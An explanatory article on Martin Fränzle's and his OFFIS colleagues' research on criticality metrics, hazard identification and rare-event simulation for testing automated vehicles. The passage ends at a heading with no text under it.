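# Martin Fränzle's research on criticality assessment and metrics for automated driving

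## Choosing a measure of how critical a traffic situation is

Criticality assessment is the part of vehicle safety engineering that measures how dangerous a traffic situation is, whether or not it ends in a crash. It grew out of traffic research of the late 1960s and 1970s, when engineers began to count conflicts between road users as well as accidents. It is now also used in testing automated vehicles, because road tests alone can hardly show that they are safe. In *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025) put the driving needed in the order of billions of kilometres. Engineers therefore test the vehicles in selected, often simulated, situations and need a measure that separates dangerous situations from harmless ones. Many such measures exist and they often give conflicting results, so engineers must first choose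 among them.

Martin Fränzle is a computer scientist at the University of Oldenburg who works on the formal and probabilistic analysis of safety-critical systems. He is also a member of OFFIS, a computer science research institute in the same city, which lists him as scientific head of its transport division and as board member for transport until December 2021. OFFIS also lists VVM (2019 to 2023) among his projects. VVM was a publicly funded German project on the safety testing of automated vehicles in cities, and it succeeded PEGASUS, which dealt with motorways. Fränzle's own papers use criticality metrics, for instance as criticality functions that steer a simulation towards dangerous events. Other researchers, several of them his colleagues at OFFIS, wrote the main survey of the metrics.

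### Scenes, scenarios and criticality

A scene is a snapshot of traffic: where everyone is at one moment and how they are moving. A scenario is a sequence of scenes. Criticality is the combined risk to everyone involved if a traffic situation continues, a definition that Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, take over from the criticality analysis of the VVM project. A criticality metric is a function that gives a scene or scenario a number expressing some aspect of its criticality. (Mathematicians reserve "metric" for a distance between two things; the usage here comes from software engineering.)

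A scene-level metric κ takes a scene S at a time t and returns a value κ(S, t) on some scale, usually the real numbers with plus and minus infinity added. An engineer can turn any scene-level metric into a scenario-level one by aggregating it over time, for example with the minimum, the mean or a quantile, but cannot derive a scene-level metric from a scenario-level one. The choice of aggregate matters because a minimum keeps one bad instant that a mean would dilute, and Westhofen and colleagues hold that nobody can yet say which aggregate is best. With more than two road users, the engineer can take either the worst value from the viewpoint of one particular car or the worst over all pairs.

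### Time to collision and required braking

The best-known metric is time to collision (TTC), the time until two road users collide if both keep their present motion. When one car follows another, with a gap d and a closing speed v, this is simply

TTC = d / v.

A second basic metric is the required deceleration, the constant braking with which the following car just avoids the collision while the car in front holds its speed. A car braking at rate a sheds a closing speed v over a relative distance of v² / (2a). Setting that distance equal to the gap gives

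a = v² / (2d).

If a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) is 30 m behind a car doing 20 m/s, the gap closes at 10 m/s and the time to collision (TTC) is 3 s. To avoid a collision, the driver needs to brake at 10² / 60, or about 1.7 m/s². If the same car is instead 90 m from a stationary queue, the gap closes at 30 m/s and TTC is again 3 s, but the required deceleration is 30² / 180, or 5 m/s². For a closing speed v and a gap d, TTC is d / v and the required deceleration is v² / (2d), which equals v / (2 × TTC). At equal TTC, the required deceleration is therefore proportional to the closing speed.

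*Criticality Metrics* (Westhofen, 2026), the online catalogue that accompanies the review, lists thresholds that show how much this matters. One scheme there classes a required deceleration below 2 m/s² as an ordinary reaction, 4 to 6 m/s² as a heavy one, and 6 m/s² or more as emergency braking. If the road surface allows only 4 m/s², the first driver can brake much harder than needed, but the second cannot stop in time. The brake threat number accounts for this by dividing the required deceleration by the available one, so a value of 1 or more means braking can no longer prevent the crash. For TTC, the catalogue records thresholds of 1 s, 1.22 s, 1.5 s and 3 s from different studies, so a TTC of 2 s is critical by the last threshold but not by the other three.

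In the third case, two cars drive at 30 m/s with 10 m between them. Their closing speed is zero, so TTC is infinite and the required deceleration is zero, although the following driver has almost no time to respond if the car in front brakes. Time headway, which is the gap divided by the following car's speed, reflects this risk. Here it is a third of a second, while Germany recommends 1.8 s and fines drivers below 0.9 s.

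### What the main variants repair

Worst-case TTC (originally called worst time to collision) drops the assumption that both vehicles keep their present motion. It takes the minimum time to a collision over all the trajectories that the two vehicles could drive. In the third case, where TTC was infinite, the 10 m gap closes in √(2 × 10 / 8), or 1.6 s, if the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² and the other holds its speed. The worst case is shorter still because the follower might also accelerate. However, worst-case TTC is much less precise than TTC. Two cars passing each other on opposite sides of a road also get a low value, because either of them could swerve. Westhofen rates the metric's sensitivity, the share of truly critical situations that it flags, as almost maximal, and its specificity, the share of harmless situations that it leaves unflagged, as low. The metric therefore suits a test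 vehicle that must select which recordings to keep while driving, since later analysis can remove the false alarms.

Time to brake distinguishes the first two cases. It is the time left before full braking can no longer avoid the collision. With braking of 8 m/s², a car closing at 10 m/s needs 6.25 m to lose that speed, so it can wait 2.4 s, until the 30 m gap has shrunk to 6.25 m. The car approaching the queue needs 56 m and has only 1.1 s, close to the 1 s threshold for a critical situation in the catalogue's sources. Similar metrics exist for steering and hard acceleration, and time to react is the largest value across all the manoeuvres considered.

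| Car at 30 m/s approaching | TTC | Required deceleration | Time to brake (8 m/s² available) | Time headway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a car at 20 m/s, 30 m ahead | 3 s | 1.7 m/s² | 2.4 s | 1.0 s |
| a stationary queue, 90 m ahead | 3 s | 5 m/s² | 1.1 s | 3.0 s |
| a car at 30 m/s, 10 m ahead | infinite | 0 | infinite | 0.3 s |

The queue is the mildest of the three situations by headway but the worst by required deceleration. Time to brake also shares a weakness with TTC, because it is finite only while a collision is predicted. In an example from Westhofen and colleagues, another car changes its heading slightly, so that the predicted trajectories just miss each other. The metric jumps to infinity although the danger has barely changed.

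Two further variants summarize TTC over a whole scenario. Time-exposed TTC is the total time TTC stays below a chosen threshold. Time-integrated TTC adds up how far TTC is below the threshold during that time. For example, with a threshold of 3 s, TTC might stay below the threshold for two seconds in each of two runs, at 2.9 s in one and at 1 s in the other. Time-exposed TTC is then 2 s for both runs, while time-integrated TTC is 0.2 s² for the first and 4 s² for the second. Both variants smooth out momentary jumps, but they depend on a threshold that, according to the catalogue, has no agreed value.

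None of this helps much where roads cross, because two cars on crossing paths collide only if they reach the same point at the same instant, and a prediction that treats each car as a moving point will almost never show that. TTC is then infinite for most scenes, including near misses. Post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving the conflict area and the other entering it, avoids the problem because it needs no prediction. The catalogue's sources treat values under 1 s or 1.5 s as critical and values above 2 s as normal. In an early comparison with collision records, it had the strongest correlation of the measures tried, but the correlation was not statistically significant. If a driver brakes hard to avoid a crash and then pulls away again, the post-encroachment time may be long enough to look safe, and if the first car stops inside the conflict area, it is undefined.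 Above all, it can be computed only after the encounter. A predictive version, which compares the times at which the two cars should reach the crossing point, works while the car is driving but again depends on a prediction model.

### Collision probabilities and reachable sets

Time to collision (TTC) and time to brake use a single predicted future. Worst-case TTC considers all possible futures and gives a wild swerve the same weight as normal driving. Other metrics fall between these two approaches and weight each possible future by its probability.

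The simplest measure to follow scores a list of hypotheses about how the road users will move. An engineer predicts several trajectories for the automated car and several for the other road users, gives each a probability, and checks every pair for a collision. For each pair that collides, the two probabilities are multiplied, and the sum of these products is the collision probability. Suppose the car has one plan, and an oncoming driver goes straight on with probability 0.7, slows down with 0.25 and turns across the car's path with 0.05. If only the turn leads to a crash, the collision probability is 0.05. The published version assumes a detailed model of the automated car, with separate dynamics for each wheel, and a simpler model of other vehicles, about which less is known. It models pedestrians as able to change direction and speed in a fixed set of steps.

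A Monte Carlo version replaces the list with random sampling. It draws steering and acceleration inputs for every object in the scene, moves the objects according to their equations of motion, and estimates how often their outlines overlap or the automated car leaves the drivable area. Its prediction model combines the physics of how a car responds to its controls with a guess about intentions, expressed as a goal function for each object that makes some paths more probable than others.

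The third approach starts from the reachable set, which contains all the states that a vehicle or other road user could reach within a given time. Worst-case TTC already uses this idea without probabilities. Its advantage is that if two reachable sets stay apart over the whole period, no collision can happen in that time, provided the sets contain every possible motion. Stochastic reachable sets add probabilities. The method divides positions, speeds and control inputs into cells and computes the region that a vehicle starting in one cell could reach in a short time step. The probability of moving to another cell is the fraction of the region's volume that lies in that cell. Repeating the step produces a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. The collision probability is then a sum over all pairs of cells in which the two vehicle bodies could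 overlap.

The metric relies on the strong assumptions that the automated car's motion is known in advance and that the positions of the two vehicles are statistically independent. The second assumption excludes cases where the other driver sees the car coming and brakes. The most demanding part of the computation has to be done beforehand for the metric to run in a moving car.

Westhofen's catalogue rates all three methods highly if the underlying models are good, and the ratings depend mostly on that condition. It lists no threshold for any of the methods, no empirical analysis of the Monte Carlo method, and no representative empirical analysis of stochastic reachable sets. The first evaluation of the hypothesis-scoring method reported no false alarms but did not examine missed dangers, which matter more here.

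### The review and its suitability analysis

Westhofen and eight co-authors wrote their review because choosing among these metrics had become a problem. It appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in 2022. The German economics ministry funded the work through VVM and SET Level, a related project on simulation-based testing. Fränzle is not an author, and his links to the review are institutional. Five of the nine authors worked at OFFIS, VVM is also on his project list, and he published a paper in 2020 with three of the nine (Birte Kramer, Christian Neurohr and Eckard Böde).

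The review covers metrics for single scenes and scenarios that treat each road user as a black box. It leaves out measures of individual components, such as the perception system, and statistics about traffic as a whole. For each metric it considers eleven properties. Six concern fit:

- whether the metric can run while the car is driving
- whether target values exist
- what kind of road user it suits
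- what kind of scenario it suits
- what inputs it needs
- what scale its output is on

Four of the properties concern a metric's quality. Sensitivity and specificity are defined above. Reliability means that a small change in criticality produces only a small change in the metric's value, and validity is how closely that value matches the actual probability and severity of an accident. The last property is the prediction model, including how far ahead it predicts and whether it covers one possible future or several.

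The importance of these properties depends on how the metric is used. A data recorder needs high sensitivity but can work with low specificity. A planning system that minimises a criticality metric while driving needs both to be high, because a car that classified every situation as dangerous would hardly move.

The suitability analysis does this in five steps. The engineer first lists the properties that matter for the application and derives requirements from them, then orders the requirements by importance, and then assesses each candidate metric together with its possible prediction models. In the fourth step, the engineer discards all metrics that fail the most important requirement. The fifth step repeats this for each remaining requirement in order of importance. If no metrics are left, the engineer must relax a requirement, look for more metrics or conclude that no suitable metric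 exists.

Westhofen and colleagues work through the example of an unprotected left turn, in which an automated car turns across the path of an oncoming vehicle. They start from a logical scenario, in which two parameters can vary within given ranges. The engineer draws random values for both parameters, simulates each concrete scenario and computes its criticality. The engineer then fits a regression model to the results and searches it for the most critical combinations of values, which become test cases. The prediction models should be simple and physics-based.

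The analysis begins with 43 metrics. Three are designed around pedestrians and cyclists and are removed because the metric must measure criticality between road vehicles, leaving 40. Another sixteen are unsuitable for urban intersections: six made for car following or motorways, eight that require a predicted collision (including TTC, time to brake and both time-aggregated forms of TTC), one that applies only to actual crashes, and one that requires the start time of an evasive manoeuvre. Of the remaining 24, two give only a yes or no, which a search algorithm cannot use. Seven more fail on validity, including worst-case TTC, which does not distinguish a harmless pass from a close encounter. None fail on reliability. Finally, a measure of the gap that drivers are willing to accept is removed because no model of such behaviour exists for automated vehicles.

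Fourteen metrics remain, including post-encroachment time and its predictive version, the required accelerations, the brake threat number and the three collision probabilities. The most familiar metric in the field is eliminated in the second round, for a manoeuvre that is routine in city driving.

The result depends on judgement, which looks inconsistent at one point. The review's formula gives a required longitudinal deceleration of zero whenever the predicted trajectories miss each other. The procedure ruled out TTC for this fault but kept required deceleration and the brake threat number. Westhofen and colleagues state that they assembled the metrics from their own experience instead of a systematic literature search. Where they found no evidence, they rated properties by expert opinion and described these ratings as hypotheses for others to test. In the April 2026 version of the catalogue,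 many metrics are still marked as having no empirical analysis or no target value available. The procedure is useful because it makes a choice explicit and open to challenge, but engineers should not treat the ratings as measurements.

### Metrics in a safety assurance process

The review by de Gelder and colleagues sorts criticality metrics into five families. Trajectory-based metrics, such as TTC, measure gaps in space or time. Manoeuvre-based metrics measure how hard a crash is to avoid, energy-based metrics measure how severe it would be, and uncertainty-based metrics measure how unpredictable the situation is. The fifth family combines several metrics, so users must decide how to weight them.

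Westhofen and colleagues describe one combination for urban intersections that needs no weights. It takes the predicted times t₁ and t₂ at which two vehicles reach their crossing point and computes |t₁² − t₂²|. If this is under 3 s², the metric returns the required acceleration, and otherwise zero. Arrivals after 1 s and 1.5 s give 1.25 s², so the metric returns the required acceleration. Arrivals after 4 s and 4.5 s are also half a second apart, but they give 4.25 s² and the metric returns zero, because a conflict that far ahead may well resolve itself.

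De Gelder and colleagues believe that no general criticality metric exists for all scenarios, and that a criticality value alone cannot establish that an automated vehicle is safe. They discuss criticality alongside five other kinds of scenario metric: completeness (whether the description contains everything needed), coverage of the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to drive, diversity, exposure (how often the scenario occurs) and complexity. Exposure matters particularly because a highly critical scenario may almost never happen.

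Their setting is the safety assurance framework of SUNRISE, a European research project. Criticality metrics are used at several stages of it. They help engineers pick concrete test scenarios from a database and decide where to run them, since a very critical scenario may be safer to run in simulation than on a test track. They also help with interpreting the results, because behaviour in a critical scenario deserves a closer look. Once the vehicle is in service, they can be part of the monitoring.

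The two reviews differ on using criticality metrics to judge individual tests. Westhofen and colleagues list pass/fail criteria for such tests as an application of the metrics, provided that good target values exist. The SUNRISE framework does not use scenario metrics directly, either to evaluate a single test or to make the final decision on the vehicle. This is the more cautious approach, since many metrics in the catalogue still lack a target value.

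## Finding the scenarios that can become hazardous

An engineer can apply a criticality metric only to situations that somebody has already recorded or imagined. Waiting for dangerous ones to occur in road tests takes too long. PEGASUS (2019) put the average distance between two fatal motorway accidents at 614 million km. It calculated that a test fleet would have to drive 6.14 billion km to show, with 95% confidence, that it has half the fatal accident rate of human drivers. Even a fleet with no fatal accidents would need about 3.7 billion km, the distance over which a fleet with exactly half the human rate would average three fatal accidents and have a 5% chance of none.

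PEGASUS therefore relied on a limited set of logical scenarios, which works only if the set includes the dangerous ones. Accident records are not enough to find them, because they describe what is dangerous for human drivers. For example, reflections from a metal crash barrier can make a radar detect an object that is not there, a problem human drivers don't have. Varying recorded scenarios can still miss dangerous ones. A harmless scenario may differ only slightly from a dangerous one, because an image classifier can classify a picture differently after changes that people hardly notice.

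*Identification and Quantification of Hazardous Scenarios for Automated Driving* (Kramer, Neurohr and colleagues, 2020) concludes that experts must search for hazards systematically, early in development. Fränzle is one of its six authors. He also co-wrote the longer German report on the same work, *Identifikation und Quantifizierung von Automationsrisiken für hochautomatisierte Fahrfunktionen* (Böde, Büker and colleagues, 2019).

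### Hazards with and without a fault

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards that arise when hardware or software fails, while ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns the risks that remain when nothing has failed. For example, low sun can blind a camera that is working as built, and the car may then miss a pedestrian. In ISO 21448, a triggering condition is the part of a scenario that sets off such behaviour.

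Kramer and colleagues worked with a preliminary version of ISO 21448 that covered only driver assistance; the final version appeared in 2022. With driver assistance, the driver is still watching, so the main concern is a car that brakes for no reason. Once the driver looks away, a car that fails to react matters more. The PEGASUS method analyzes both kinds of hazard together and adds what the two standards lacked for automated driving.

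### From a component model to a hazardous scenario

The method was tried on the PEGASUS highway chauffeur, a conceptual system for German motorways. It drives at up to 130 km/h, changes lanes, follows stop-and-go traffic and brakes in an emergency. The driver does not have to watch the road but must be able to take over within a set time.

In one scenario from the trial, the car drives through fog, which impairs its lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and enters a tunnel, where poor light impairs its cameras. A much slower car then pulls in from the left, outside the front radar's field of view. Kramer and colleagues present this scenario as a finished result. The entries given here for the earlier steps are illustrative but follow their rules.

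Step 1 is to build a model of the system that shows what information each component receives and passes on, from the sensors through scene interpretation to manoeuvre planning.

In step 2 the engineers look for hazardous behaviour, beginning with the vehicle as a whole. They pair each basic traffic scenario with each basic manoeuvre, such as following or changing lane, and apply a list of keywords to every pair. This technique, known as a hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry of the 1970s. The list adds new keywords, such as "outdated" and "falsified", to the classical ones (no, less, more, too early, too late). For the manoeuvre "approach", "too late" means that the car brakes too late behind a slower one. The engineers write down the effect, the possible hazard (a rear-end collision) and any other condition required for the hazard (a large difference in speed).

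The engineers then apply the same keywords to the input, computation and output of every component and trace how each deviation affects the vehicle's behaviour. For example, if the perception system reports the slower car too late, the planner brakes too late, a behaviour the first table already lists. If a deviation causes behaviour missing from the first table, they add it. They also note possible triggers in the environment and estimate how well a human driver would cope with them.

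Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) point out in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* that in system-theoretic process analysis, a related technique, analysts who forget a hazardous behaviour also miss its causes. The PEGASUS method's loop back to the first table gives experts a second chance to find a forgotten behaviour, though both searches depend on what the experts can imagine.

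Step 3 traces the causes with a fault tree, a diagram that branches down from the hazard to the events that could produce it. Kramer and colleagues distinguish random hardware faults, design faults and faults in the specification, including wrong assumptions about the environment. Their main addition is a gate that lets a fault pass upwards only under a stated environmental condition. In the tunnel example, the car fails to detect the slower vehicle only if all three sensors miss it. The lidar fault passes upwards in fog, the camera fault in poor light, and the radar fault when the other car comes from the side.

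In steps 4 and 5, the engineers build a model of the environment, reduce the tree to its environmental conditions and express these in the model's terms. They also order the conditions in time, because the fog, tunnel and slow car must come together in the right sequence. The result is a formal scenario, which they can draw as a Traffic Sequence Chart, using a graphical language with a precise meaning. This scenario is still more abstract than a logical scenario, so a test engineer has to add ranges for speeds and gaps.

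### Putting a number on the scenario

Step 6 estimates an upper limit for the probability of the hazard. Each environmental condition i has an exposure eᵢ, its probability per hour of driving, and an error rate μᵢ, the probability that the fault spreads when the condition is present. If nobody knows the error rate, the engineers set it to 1. For a hazard H in a basic scenario Z, the bound is

P(H ∩ Z) ≤ P(Z) · Σⱼ Πᵢ μᵢeᵢ.

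The product runs over the conditions in one minimal combination j that is enough to trigger the hazard, and the sum runs over all such combinations.

Suppose the tunnel scenario is the only combination, P(Z) is 1, and the exposures are 0.02 for fog, 0.05 for entering a tunnel and 0.05 for a slow car pulling in from the left. With all error rates at 1, the bound is 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If tests then show that the lidar fails in 10% of fog cases and the cameras in 10% of tunnel entries, the bound falls to 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

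The engineers assign the bound to one of four probability classes and combine that class with the severity of the possible harm to decide whether the system needs changes and how effective they must be. ISO 26262 also includes controllability, the chance that the people involved can still avert the harm. Kramer and colleagues leave it out because people inside an automated car can hardly intervene.

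Step 7 reverses the calculation. If a regulator allowed at most 10⁻⁷ per hour, the product of the three error rates in the example could be at most 0.002. The manufacturer could improve the sensors, bar the system from driving in fog or make it drive more slowly. Such changes alter the system or its conditions of use, so the engineers may have to start again at step 1.

The trial showed that the method is workable on a realistic system. It is still unknown whether it finds more hazards than other methods. The paper leaves a comparison with system-theoretic process analysis and the existing standards to later work, and a full answer is expected only from hazard rates in real traffic.

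The bound holds only if the combinations cover every way the hazard can arise, so a forgotten cause makes it too low. Multiplying the exposures also treats the conditions as independent. The method includes a search for common causes, but the formula has no term for them. Drivers slow down in fog, for example, so slow cars probably pull in more often then than the product implies.

### The VVM criticality analysis

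Kramer and colleagues wanted to extend their work to cities and to combine expert judgement with data. VVM pursued that aim with a different method, criticality analysis, which Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2021) described in *Criticality Analysis for the Verification and Validation of Automated Vehicles*. Fränzle did not co-write the paper. The PEGASUS method starts from the components of a particular system, while criticality analysis is done before a system is designed and examines the traffic in which a whole class of vehicles will have to drive.

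The basic unit of the analysis is the criticality phenomenon, a factor or combination of factors in a scenario that is associated with increased criticality. One example is occlusion, where something hides one road user from another. Experts collect candidates, define them precisely enough for a computer to find them in data, and check whether criticality metrics are higher when the candidates are present.

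If they are, the next task is to find out whether the factor is a cause. Rain makes the road slippery but also reduces visibility, so a raw comparison of slippery and dry roads mixes the two effects. Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, use Judea Pearl's theory of causality to separate them. The engineer draws a graph with arrows from causes to effects, in which the factor is a yes/no variable X and a criticality metric φ is the outcome. The average causal effect is

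E[φ | do(X = yes)] − E[φ | do(X = no)],

where "do" stands for setting the factor from outside instead of merely observing it. If the graph is right, it shows which other variables the engineer must measure to estimate this difference from ordinary traffic data. For low road friction on a curve or at a junction, one sufficient set has nine variables, including tyre temperature, tyre pressure and planned steering. Drone recordings of traffic contain no tyre data, so existing recordings often cannot answer the question.

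The last product is a set of abstract scenarios. These are formal descriptions that contain the factor and its causal relations, and engineers derive concrete tests from them. *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial with 100,000 simulated variants of a car approaching a zebra crossing as a pedestrian steps out. The variants differed in speeds, the point of collision and three factors: parked vehicles that hide the pedestrian, low friction and fog. Average criticality rose with the number of factors present.

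The simulation's design partly caused this outcome, since the simulated pedestrian could not react and the car braked only once its camera had detected the pedestrian. The outcome also depended on the choice of metric. One metric gave almost its maximum value to a slow car that had stopped safely just before the crossing, while another did not single out such cases. By the end of VVM, the researchers had modelled and checked causal relations for only a few factors.

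### What the accident records contain

The largest application of the analysis used GIDAS, a German database of accidents that specialists have investigated in depth. Schoenawa and Neurohr report in *Identification and Analysis of Criticality Phenomena within the GIDAS database* that the analysis covered 166 candidate factors and 12,997 urban accidents involving a passenger car. According to the 2023 report by Neurohr and colleagues, only 116 of the factors could be looked up in the database. (The text of that report gives 15,417 accidents, but its counts and percentages fit 12,997.) The median accident had six factors. One fatal accident had 16, including night, rain, dark clothing, tram rails and a road user who ran a red light.

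The study computes the risk for human drivers that goes with a factor as

risk = P(factor) × P(accident | factor) × P(severity | accident, factor).

The three terms are exposure, controllability and severity. The first two cannot be estimated from an accident database, because it contains no journeys that ended safely. But by Bayes' theorem, their product equals P(accident) × P(factor | accident), which can be estimated from accident statistics. The published figures imply about 825 injury accidents per billion km in German cities. Occlusion was present in 22.9% of the cases, which gives 189 accidents per billion km. Of these, 17.2% caused at least serious injury, which gives about 33 per billion km.

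| Factor | Share of the 12,997 accidents | Injury accidents per billion km | At least serious injury | Fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing paths | 55.1% | 455 | 70.3 | 1.4 |
| Occlusion | 22.9% | 189 | 32.6 | 0.4 |
| Another road user violates right of way | 20.3% | 168 | 30.2 | 0.9 |

Occlusion accompanies more accidents than right-of-way violations, but violations are associated with about twice the fatal risk. Such values can serve as a benchmark for automated vehicles to beat. They are less useful for finding causes. Because the calculation leaves out exposure, it cannot distinguish a common, fairly harmless factor from a rare, dangerous one. Hard braking ranks first with 476 accidents per billion km, ahead of intersections, although drivers often brake hard because a situation is already dangerous.

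The counts also illustrate the independence problem in the PEGASUS bound. Occlusion and a right-of-way violation occur together in 1,158 of the accidents, but only about 606 would be expected if the two were independent. Accidents are a selected sample, so the ratio may differ in general traffic, but an error of this size is enough to put a scenario in the wrong probability class.

### Whether the list of factors is finite

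Both approaches have limits. GIDAS investigators rely partly on the memory of the people involved, and they record only accidents with injuries, so the database contains no near misses and no situations that people handle easily but an automated system might not. Expert analysis can find these cases, as the tunnel scenario shows, but it misses whatever the experts fail to think of, and its probabilities are often estimates. Neither approach finds a sensor weakness that nobody has thought of and no vehicle has yet encountered.

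How much this matters depends on two assumptions behind the criticality analysis: that the number of relevant factors is limited and manageable, and that each factor leaves traces in a growing body of data and knowledge. These assumptions also matter for ISO 21448. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) note in *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* that the standard requires developers to reduce the set of unknown hazardous scenarios.

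The accident study gives limited support for the first assumption. Only 94 of the 12,997 accidents contained none of the 116 factors, but the list includes intersections and speed, which are so common in city traffic that few accidents could involve none of the factors. A later VVM database, which also covers factors that affect sensors, held 299 entries in March 2022. Engineers can keep such a list short by using broad terms, such as "adverse weather" for hail and heavy rain, but they need the specific condition for a test.

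Combinations of factors are a bigger difficulty. Neurohr (2021) describes edge cases as such combinations in his workshop slides, *Criticality Analysis as part of the VVMethods Safety Argumentation*. With 116 factors, there are 6,670 possible pairs and 253,460 possible triples. The tunnel scenario combines three factors. Many combinations are impossible or harmless, but a finite list of factors does not by itself give a manageable list of scenarios.

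The second assumption is weakest for automated vehicles. Records of human driving do not include lidar failures in fog, and data on automated driving will accumulate only as the vehicles enter service. The researchers' wording has become more cautious. The 2021 slides associate this assumption with completeness, while the slides for VVM's final event, *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems*, Neurohr (2023), use the term saturation, the point at which more data stops revealing new factors. Neurohr and colleagues say that neither assumption can be proved and do not claim their list is complete. Because new vehicles and traffic rules can bring new factors, they want developers to keep updating and checking the data even after saturation.

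## Estimating how often critical events occur and how much testing is needed

Once engineers have a scenario that could become hazardous, they need to know how often it does. The obvious method is Monte Carlo simulation: run the scenario many times with random inputs and count the critical events, the runs in which a criticality function reaches a set threshold. If a critical event has probability P, the relative standard error of the estimate after N runs is

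√((1 − P) / (PN)).

Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 million runs, of which only about 100 contain the event. In *Testing a Battery Management System via Criticality-Based Rare Event Simulation*, Grujic, Henning and colleagues (2021) give a consistent figure of at least a million runs for a probability of 10⁻⁴.

Showing only that the probability lies below a limit takes fewer runs. If N runs contain no critical event, the 99% upper bound on the probability is about 4.6 / N, so 4.6 million such runs are enough for a limit of 10⁻⁶. Detailed simulations are too slow even for this many runs. Fränzle and his co-authors used one driving simulation that took a week to complete 10,000 runs. At that speed, 4.6 million runs would take about nine years and 100 million about 190 years.

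### Sampling rare cases on purpose

Importance sampling means sampling rare cases more often than they occur and weighting the results to remove the bias. The engineer replaces the original probability p(x) of each run x with a proposal distribution q(x), which produces dangerous runs more often. The estimate is

P̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i is critical and 0 otherwise.

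Suppose a crash happens only if the driver looks away at the wrong moment, with probability 0.001, and then steers back too late, also with probability 0.001, so the true probability of a crash is 10⁻⁶. If the engineer raises both probabilities to 0.5, a quarter of the runs end in a crash. Each crash is weighted by (0.001 × 0.001) / (0.5 × 0.5), or 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the estimate still averages 10⁻⁶. Reaching a relative standard error of 10% now takes 300 runs instead of 100 million.

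The estimate is unbiased as long as q gives every possible critical run some chance of occurring. Choosing q is the hard part, and it was easier in the example because the engineer already knew which two choices lead to the crash. The ideal q would generate only critical runs, in their original proportions, but constructing it requires the probability that the engineer wants to estimate.

### Guided simulation of a distracted driver

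Guided simulation searches for the dangerous choices automatically. Fränzle wrote two papers on it with Puch, Wortelen and other colleagues. The aim was to find out whether an assistance system can distract drivers enough to endanger them. *Using Guided Simulation to Improve a Model-Based Design Process* (2012) set out the concept, but the first implementation was too slow. *Evaluation of Drivers Interaction with Assistant Systems Using Criticality Driven Guided Simulation* (2013) presented a faster algorithm.

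The set-up couples a driving simulator with CASCaS, a computer model of how a driver perceives, decides and acts. The simulated driver follows a winding road at 100 km/h with two goals: staying in the middle of the lane and solving tasks on a display in the centre console. It switches between these goals at random, with probabilities that depend on the situation, and also chooses at random among rules for carrying out each task. The researchers had validated the model against 17 human drivers. For this experiment they added a bridge with a pillar 2.5 m from the centre of the lane. The criticality function was the smallest distance between the centre of the car and the pillar during a run, though the minimum TTC would also have been possible.

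A run contains thousands of random choices, and very few of them matter. A glance at the display is harmless on most of the road but dangerous just before the bridge. The guidance algorithm, Threshold Uncertainty Tree Search (TUTS), therefore stores all earlier runs in a tree that branches at each choice, so that it can treat the same choice differently at different times. For each node v it records the criticality values of the runs that passed through it, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With a threshold τ, it computes

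z(v) = (τ − μ) / σ,

the distance between the threshold and the average outcome in standard deviations. The node then gets the weight

w(v) = 1 / (|z(v)| + 1)^f,

and the algorithm picks each option with a probability proportional to its weight. The exponent f is 0.5 + 0.5n, where n is the number of visits to the least visited option, so the preference becomes stronger as evidence builds up. The algorithm tries every option at least twice before it uses the weights.

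For example, suppose the threshold is 0.5 m, and looking at the road has so far led to distances with a mean of 2.4 m and a standard deviation of 0.2 m, while looking at the display has led to a mean of 2.0 m and a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The z-values are −9.5 for the road and −3 for the display. The algorithm picks the display with a probability of 81% after two visits to each option, and 97% after six. If the unguided driver model would look at the display in 10% of cases, picking the display after six visits multiplies the run's weight by 0.1 / 0.97. Choices outside the algorithm's control keep their original probabilities and do not affect the weight.

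Puch and colleagues compared 10,000 random runs with two sets of 10,000 guided runs. In 7,272 of the random runs, the smallest distance was about 2.4 m, close to the value for a car in the middle of the lane. When the algorithm controlled only the switching between goals, the car drifted furthest to the side about a second before it reached the pillar. Letting the algorithm control the rules too corrected the timing but made the tree grow much faster.

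In 2018 Puch and Fränzle, now working with Sebastian Gerwinn, added probabilities and confidence intervals. Of 10,000 random runs, the closest two had passed about 0.7 m from the pillar. Nearly 10% of the guided runs came within 0.5 m, and the closest came within about 0.1 m. The researchers estimated the probability of coming that close at 5 × 10⁻¹³, with a 99% confidence interval from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹¹. Random sampling could show only that this probability was below 7 × 10⁻⁴.

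The three researchers argue that a safety check needs a low upper bound more than a narrow interval. Guided simulation confirmed with 99% confidence that the car comes within 1 m of the pillar in fewer than one in 10,000 runs, while random sampling was inconclusive. The two random runs at 0.7 m are compatible with this result, because even with a true probability of 10⁻⁴, about 26% of batches of 10,000 would contain two or more such runs.

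They also tested the algorithm on a simple problem with a known answer, a randomly bouncing ball that hits a small hole with probability 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. Each of the 10,000 tests used 1,500 runs. Random sampling estimated the probability as zero in about 91% of the tests. TUTS came within 25% of the true value in only 3,340 tests, compared with 2,065 for the cross-entropy method, an established technique that repeatedly fits the proposal to the most critical runs of the last batch. With batches well above 2,000 runs, the cross-entropy method produced fewer severe underestimates than TUTS.

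In the Oldenburg doctoral thesis *Statistisches Model Checking mittels geführter Simulation im Kontext modellbasierter Entwicklung sicherheitskritischer Fahrerassistenzsysteme*, Puch (2019) reports that guided simulation can capture events with probabilities well below 10⁻⁹. These probabilities apply to the driver model, and data from 17 people cannot show whether several unlikely lapses coincide as rarely in real drivers as they do in the model.

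### How a poor criticality function misleads the search

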